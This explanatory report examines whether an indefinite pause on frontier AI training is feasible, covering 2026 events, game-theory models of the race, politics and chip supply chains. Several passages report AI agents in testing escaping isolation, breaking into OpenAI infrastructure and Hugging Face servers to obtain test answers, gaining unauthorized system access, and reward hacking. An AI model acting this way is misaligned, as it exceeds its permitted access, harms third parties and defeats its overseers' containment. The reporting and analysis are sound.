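# Is an indefinite pause on frontier AI development feasible, and why plan for its failure?

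## What an indefinite pause means and how it became a practical question

An indefinite pause on frontier AI development would stop the training of AI models more capable than the best existing ones. It would have no end date and would last until stated conditions hold or the parties agree to lift it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, such as GPT-6 Astra, which the US company OpenAI launched in September 2026. No government or company has ever imposed such a pause. Supporters want one because they expect AI systems to take over building their own successors, possibly before anyone knows how to control them. Many supporters also back insurance plans, which are work done now to reduce the danger if no pause comes, or if a pause is too short or breaks down.

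### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model consists mainly of weights, a vast set of numbers that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents and code, and corrects the weights slightly after every batch of predictions. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its general knowledge. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this stage to turn a model into an agent, a program that can work through a long task on its own with tools such as a web browser. A known weakness of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which the model learns to collect the reward in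 a way its trainers did not intend, for instance by cheating on the test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

Training creates or improves a model, while inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a customer. Both need compute, meaning the chips and the calculations they perform. The largest training runs need a lot of it at once. OpenAI built Astra with more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The same chips can be used to run models for customers the next day. Training by reinforcement learning also includes inference, because the model must run to produce the attempts that the grader scores. A rule that forbids training but permits inference is therefore harder to apply inside a data center than to state.

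Each large training run involves a cycle of research work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior, and merge what works into the main run. In automated AI research, AI systems do this work. By September 2026 OpenAI had what it calls an automated research intern, which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week recovering 23% of the gap between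 the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

If AI systems did all of this work, each generation could design the next, which is called recursive self-improvement, and progress would depend more on the supply of compute than on people. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, might not keep up. Anthropic also warns that the rare misbehavior of current models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. Someone who takes that warning seriously will want development to stop before AI systems can build their successors without people, while humans can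 still evaluate the systems.

Experts disagree about how near that point is. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch", according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). He objected that the evidence concerned faster programming under human oversight, not AI that improves itself. Anthropic's own data partly support him. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a detour, its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic responds that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so automating this part alone would speed up progress overall even if models never learned to choose good problems.

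### Four proposals that share a name

"Pause" can refer to any of four arrangements, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

| Proposal | What ends it | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop of fixed length | A date | Training models above a set capability until then | Use of existing models, smaller training runs, preparation for the next large run |
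| Stop until conditions hold | A test that the parties set beforehand and expect to pass | The listed training, until the test comes out well | Use of existing models, and the work needed to pass |
| Indefinite pause | Conditions that nobody can date, or a joint decision to lift it | Training any more capable frontier model | Use of existing models, and research that does not raise frontier capability |
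| Pacing | Nothing in particular, since it is a limit on speed | Raising capability faster than an agreed rate, or before safety work is ready | Training more capable models, more slowly |

All four leave existing models in service, so a company that relied on a coding agent before an indefinite pause could keep using it but would not get a successor.

The boundary between the second and third rows is blurry. Engineers can meet a condition such as "until we have patched this flaw and tested the patch" in weeks. But "until we know how to control a system far more intelligent than we are" might take decades to meet, or never be met, so a stop with that condition is indefinite whatever it is called.

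Pacing is the arrangement that news reports most often confuse with a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing inside one company, a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field. Only pacing across the field restrains competitors, and Anthropic says it needs coordination that outsiders can verify.

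### From the 2023 letter to "When AI builds itself"

The first widely known request was for a temporary pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Other AI development could continue. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

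In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The ban would be indefinite, lasting until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Banning only superintelligence forbids less than halting all frontier training. But nobody can say in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a government enforcing the ban would probably have to halt development well before that point.

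The companies were moving away from a pause at the time. Anthropic had once committed to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. On June 4, it published "When AI builds itself", by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing, and expected to use that option itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Commentators read the piece as asking for more than it did. They took it for a call to stop, and Fudan University describes it as calling on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. "When AI builds itself" says a credible pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions,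 and would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. One laboratory could pause alone at any time, but the main effect would be to change who leads.

The timing drew suspicion. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days earlier, and it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days later. The timing is a fair reason to doubt the company's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the company listed the right conditions.

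### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking. On July 10 one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the web, and over the next two days agents gained control of servers there. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company acknowledged its part on July 21.

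Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. The law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *AI Pacing Agreements* puts the number that escaped at about 1,200. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that examined the episode, interpreted the agents' behavior as score-seeking, not as part of a longer-term scheme. The episode matters for the pause debate because OpenAI had not released the main model involved and never meant to. Restricting which models companies may sell would therefore not have prevented the break-in, but restricting which models they may train might have.

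On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked only that the US government back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They set no date, proposed no limit on any training run and did not demand that anyone slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself. A few went further in their personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that survival required coordinating to slow the race.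 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

By then OpenAI had begun to stop some of its own work. On July 20 it shut down the service that ran isolated environments for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. On August 18 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*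 (2026) that the large run restarted on August 28 and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

OpenAI kept using its chips in the meantime. On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI concluded that when new controls close off one use of compute, researchers find another. A stop that covers only one model or method may therefore redirect research more than slow it.

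Anthropic disclosed its own pause on August 31. It had reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside testing, and on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another case. In response, Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks) for several weeks. It also suspended outside hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own. The company reported no halt to pretraining or to lower-risk environments, so Nolan's statement that it "paused training of unreleased models" is too broad. By the end of August, the outside and internal hacking tests and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring software.

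On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, setting common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and cooperating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced agreement within hours, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, which notes that the plan fell short of the outright halt some lawmakers wanted.

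OpenAI stopped again eight days later. On September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause did not cover less capable models, and it would end once the company had confirmed the repair and finished further attack tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the hardened systems and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day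 pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had escaped.

None of these was indefinite or covered the whole industry. Each company decided which of its own runs to stop and when they were safe to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in early September that the changes were a good first step, but that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Even the executives who asked for pacing did not want what the 2025 statement had asked for. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

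## Who would have to agree, and what keeps them racing

Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is mostly about what other people will do. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in the summer of 2026 that a company can halt some of its own training for weeks. A halt lasting years would need every developer near the frontier to join and governments to enforce it. Fudan University reads Anthropic's June report as implying that the United States and China would both have to take part. Neither government has offered to, although many of the people closest to the work say the race alarms them. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing forward at all costs absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A little game theory explains how people can dislike a race and still have good reasons to stay in it.

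### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies or two countries, A and B, must each choose whether to stop or race without knowing what the other will choose. Each cell of the table scores one outcome, with A's score first and B's second. The scores are made up, and their ranking matters more than their exact values.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

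If B stops, A scores 3 by stopping and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and score 1 each, when both could have scored 3 by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other does. The solution is to change the scores, for instance with penalties heavy enough that neither side gains by cheating.

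Scoring victory at 4 assumes that the winner benefits from it. If a hurried race could end with nobody in control of the winning system, victory is worth less. In the next table, its score is 2 instead of 4, and all other scores are unchanged.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now if B stops, A prefers to stop too, because it gets 3 by stopping and 2 by racing. Neither side wants to cheat on an agreement that is holding. This is an assurance game, which is much more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual racing is still stable. If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Two sides that both prefer a mutual stop can therefore keep racing indefinitely because each expects the other to race.

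The scores also determine how much each side must trust the other. If *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B will stop, stopping gives A an average score of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is better only if *p* is above one half. If A could catch B cheating early and recover some of the lost ground, so that being cheated scored 0.5 instead of 0, *p* would only have to be above one third.

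Much of the dispute about a pause is about which table is correct, and a small change in someone's estimate of the danger can move them from one to the other. Suppose that losing control of the winning system scores −6, and that the chance of this is *q*. Winning a race against a rival that has stopped is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 4 − 10*q*. At a risk of 5% this is 3.5, more than the 3 from a joint stop, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20% it is 2, and the race is an assurance game. The two payoffs are equal at 10%. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said on X that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Someone who put the risk at 1% could conclude by the same logic that stopping was foolish.

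A loss of control would hurt A even if A had stopped, so a full accounting would also lower both of A's scores in the column where B races. That alone gives A no reason to stop, because if B races anyway and A's racing adds nothing to the danger, A is still better off with a chance of winning. A would do better to stop alone only if its own racing made the danger much worse, for example by pushing B to skip safety tests.

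Real rivals, unlike A and B, are not evenly matched. A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models a race between a leader and a laggard, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure anyone is that the prize exists. In the model, both sides may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being cheated, as in the assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting in the model, but cutting its chip supply does not. If that holds in the real world, evidence of danger that convinces Beijing matters more than the US debate assumes. The finding is a reason to share evidence with China, but not a strong reason to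 drop chip controls, which could still give the leader time.

### Companies a few months apart

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading US laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. With rivals that close, a delay of a few weeks is a real concession. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

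The companies are also competing for capital. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to dominate the market ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The article cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent, in which pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died. Scientists have sometimes managed better. The Asilomar conference of 1975 helped keep research on new DNA techniques from outrunning the understanding of their risks, but the scientists there were not working amid a rush for profits.

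Investors have so far tolerated small delays. OpenAI put off going public this year while it continues its safety efforts, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading after a six-week postponement is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long pause. An investor can wait until January for a better model, but an indefinite pause would remove the future models that much of the share price depends on.

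Even companies that wanted to stop together might not be legally free to agree on it. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell, and a joint limit on new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to start addressing safety. The two statements are compatible because a company can add tests and monitoring by itself without breaking any antitrust rule, while several companies would need permission to limit the pace of development together.

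Smaller competitors don't want the leading companies to get an antitrust waiver. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian laboratory Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under the protection of one, The Times of Israel reported. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, argued that rules suited to companies with large legal teams help incumbents keep out new competitors. He added that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The economist George Stigler held that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express applies his theory to the AI companies. The leading companies' self-interest doesn't reduce the danger, but it makes them a poor choice to draft the terms of a stop, even if no stop can work without them.

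It's hard to tell from a company's statements whether it would honor a joint stop, because a company that only hopes its rivals will stop first also has reason to call for one. Its lobbying is better evidence. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

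### Amodei's ladder

The last step of Amodei's September plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He described four possible agreements, each harder to reach than the one before.

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users to do so.
2. Testing of powerful models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
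3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. "Full pacing, or even 'pause'", in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

The order fits the payoff tables. A country that honors a ban on AI-designed pathogens gives up almost nothing in the race, so it loses little ground if the other side cheats. If the other side cheats on a full pause, it could lose everything it was racing for. Amodei thinks a speed limit falls in between, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. Satellites can count missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that nobody has built an instrument to measure the speed of self-improvement from outside.

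Amodei doesn't want US companies to slow down alone while Chinese ones keep advancing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop Chinese developers from stealing models or cheaply copying them through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He argues that a wider US lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits. But deliberately widening its lead over China would be a poor way for the US to build the trust that an assurance game requires. The timing also conflicts with Amodei's own fear that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, years before the wider lead would help negotiations.

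Altman supports pacing but has said explicitly that it does not mean stopping. He wrote on X that progress would continue to be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. He thought these measures were well worthwhile and that no amount of competitive pressure on the United States justified recklessness. Elon Musk responded to Amodei's essay by saying he was "right", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), but agreement of that kind does not commit anyone to an indefinite pause.

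People who want a stop find all of this far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the situation to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei proposed slowing to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. After Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, Häggström revised the proposed speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The metaphor depends on the cliff being close and invisible. Amodei believes that careful developers can see the dangers well enough to continue, and that some of the others won't stop.

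### What Washington and Beijing have said

The Trump administration gives two reasons for refusing to pause, and they fit different games. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause". On its own, that reason fits an assurance game, and a verified Chinese pause would remove it. He then added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Trump went further after hosting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and put its lead over China at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters. A president who thinks that way would want to keep going even if China stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

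The summit nevertheless produced the first small agreements. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points from the Chinese side. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Neither the accord nor the agreements between the two governments limit AI training.

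Republican losses in the November midterm elections did not change the administration's position. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow any, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements to manage.

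Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The commitment comes from Bessent's account to CNBC and appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This puts the two governments on roughly the bottom rung of Amodei's ladder, and there has been talk of exchanging methods that belong to the next rung. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

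Chinese officials sound more willing to regulate, but in these statements they don't offer to limit China's own training. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He repeated the point to Trump in November, according to Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi has also called for wider access to AI. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Spreading capable models that widely would make a later stop harder to enforce.

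Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi's public remarks were more cautious, and Chinese state media have been hostile to the US version of pacing. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, dismissed Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve US dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint is hardly surprising, since much of the plan concerns keeping chips and models out of China. Xi's remarks leave room for a joint limit, but Washington has not proposed one.

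### A forced withdrawal and a lawsuit

The US government has already shown that it can take a frontier model out of service. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Before allowing one of them, Fable, to return, the administration required Anthropic to fix a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with forbidden tasks.

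A newsletter issue written a week into the shutdown, *AI #173*, called that condition impossible. A model that can write secure code also understands how attackers break insecure code, so Anthropic could either loosen its filters or take away much of the model's ability to program. The same issue put the chance that the withdrawal would end by July 1 at slightly under 50%, and it ended that day. The episode is evidence that governments have some power over AI companies, since a single department removed two leading products without new legislation. But the withdrawal only stopped people from using finished models. It did not restrict training, and it applied to one company in one country for less than three weeks.

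On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. For the companies, a court order would have a large advantage over a voluntary pause because it would bind all five at once, and none would have to trust the others or fear antitrust law. It would not bind developers in China, so the administration's objection would remain. An appeals court could also overturn a halt ordered over the White House's opposition.

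In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, without waiting for 2027. Her call for a stop goes further than what most of the public has asked for.

### What the public wants

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, released in October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China.

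These figures show wide discomfort with the pace, but not support for an indefinite ban. Someone who wants new models every nine months instead of every six could answer "too fast", and so could someone who wants no more of them. Those three answers gave respondents no way to ask for a stop and no reason to consider its downsides.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a poll that came closer to the question. YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults between September 16 and 18, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A country can do both only if its rival slows down more than it does, and China's public could reasonably want the same advantage for China. A politician who followed this poll would therefore have public support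 for slowing down, but only as long as the United States didn't fall behind.

In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The wording may have influenced the result, since few people will say that they oppose being careful, and a voter could choose that answer while imagining better testing and no delay. The same voters split almost evenly over who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A government can easily outlast broad public concern when people don't agree on what they want done.

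### The case that it is too early

Some opponents of a pause think the argument for one is premature, because stopping now would do definite harm to avert a danger that may be decades away. The harm could include delayed cures. Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also thinks calls to pause in 2023 made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Sceptics can say the same of today's models. Amodei concedes that no current AI can build its successor without human involvement, and Marcus objected in June that faster programming under human supervision is poor evidence that an AI soon will.

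If they are right, the payoff scores make the race a prisoner's dilemma again. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving during the years in question, and people have a 20% chance of losing control of it if it does. The combined risk is 4%, so winning alone scores 3.6, more than the 3 from a joint stop. But doubts about superintelligence reduce the value of winning as well as the danger. If nothing decisive is near, a Chinese lead of a few months would not determine the rest of the century, and Bessent's reason for racing becomes much weaker, so a consistent sceptic should oppose a reckless race as well as a stop.

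The events of 2026 have weakened the sceptics' position on timing. In September an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, within days of the company's announcement that it had an automated research intern. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, so some of the danger doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence arrives. The sceptics' argument for weighing the risk against the benefits lost remains strong. An indefinite stop gives up benefits every year, and its supporters have to show that the risk justifies all of those years, not only the next one or two.

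### The odds of a deal

Few people who have assessed the politics expect an agreement soon. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a slowdown is possible in theory, but that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, according to The Times of Israel. Alberto, who took Amodei's intentions seriously, concluded from Trump's refusal and the Chinese reaction that a slowdown wasn't going to happen.

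*AI 2040*, a published plan that depends on a deal between governments, estimates a 5 to 20% chance that its plan or something like it will happen. That estimate is a judgment, because there is no record of similar treaties to check it against. Still, people who have worked out a plan in detail have more reason than most to be hopeful about it, and even they think it will probably fail.

Each side's doubt that the other will stop also helps keep the race going. In the assurance game above, a side that thinks its rival has a 20% chance of stopping scores 0.6 on average by stopping and 1.2 by racing. It therefore races, which confirms its rival's pessimism. To change that calculation, each side would need more than speeches about shared danger. It would need better evidence that the other had stopped, or less to lose if it hadn't, and both depend heavily on who controls the chips.

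## Controlling the chips that training needs

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms as the three things that make AI systems more capable. Most plans for a pause start with the chips, because algorithms are hard to control when people can email or memorize them. The chips for a frontier training run fill several buildings, use as much electricity as a city and cost billions of dollars, and nearly all of them come from the same few factories. A government that knows where the chips are can check whether a rival has stopped training. If it can also limit how many chips exist, a rival would gain less by cheating.

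### From a German mirror to a Texas data center

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no factory that can make them. Making a chip starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The main wafer suppliers are Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and Siltronic of Germany, according to *Building the Pause Button* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

A lithography machine prints the circuits onto the wafer with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, which glass absorbs, so the machine focuses it with mirrors instead of lenses. One German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines. Each machine costs about $200 million and, according to a commentary in Mint, travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

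The machines go to a fabrication plant, or fab, which spends months building up the circuits layer by layer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. In a blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, explains that TSMC is so hard to copy because no single employee knows how to make such a chip, so a competitor can't get the knowledge by hiring a few people.

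The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's weights while it works. This memory is a stack of chips placed right beside the processor, so that data travels only millimeters. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. The next step, advanced packaging, mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work too.

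Finally, the chips go into racks in a data center, where a fast network connects them. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training relies heavily on this network because tens of thousands of processors must all share their results with one another before the next step can begin. Nvidia also leads in networking equipment.

Some of the controls already exist. The Dutch government requires permits to export ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. The machines also have remote kill switches, meant mostly for an invasion of Taiwan, and PauseAI concludes that in some ways the pause button has already been built. But shutting down the machines would also stop them from making processors for phones and laptops, and new chips for running existing AI models. A pause that leaves today's AI services in place needs finer control.

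### A treaty that leaves the chips running

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to monitor the world's AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and recruit as many other countries as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) names the agreement as one of two deals that the United States should try to negotiate.

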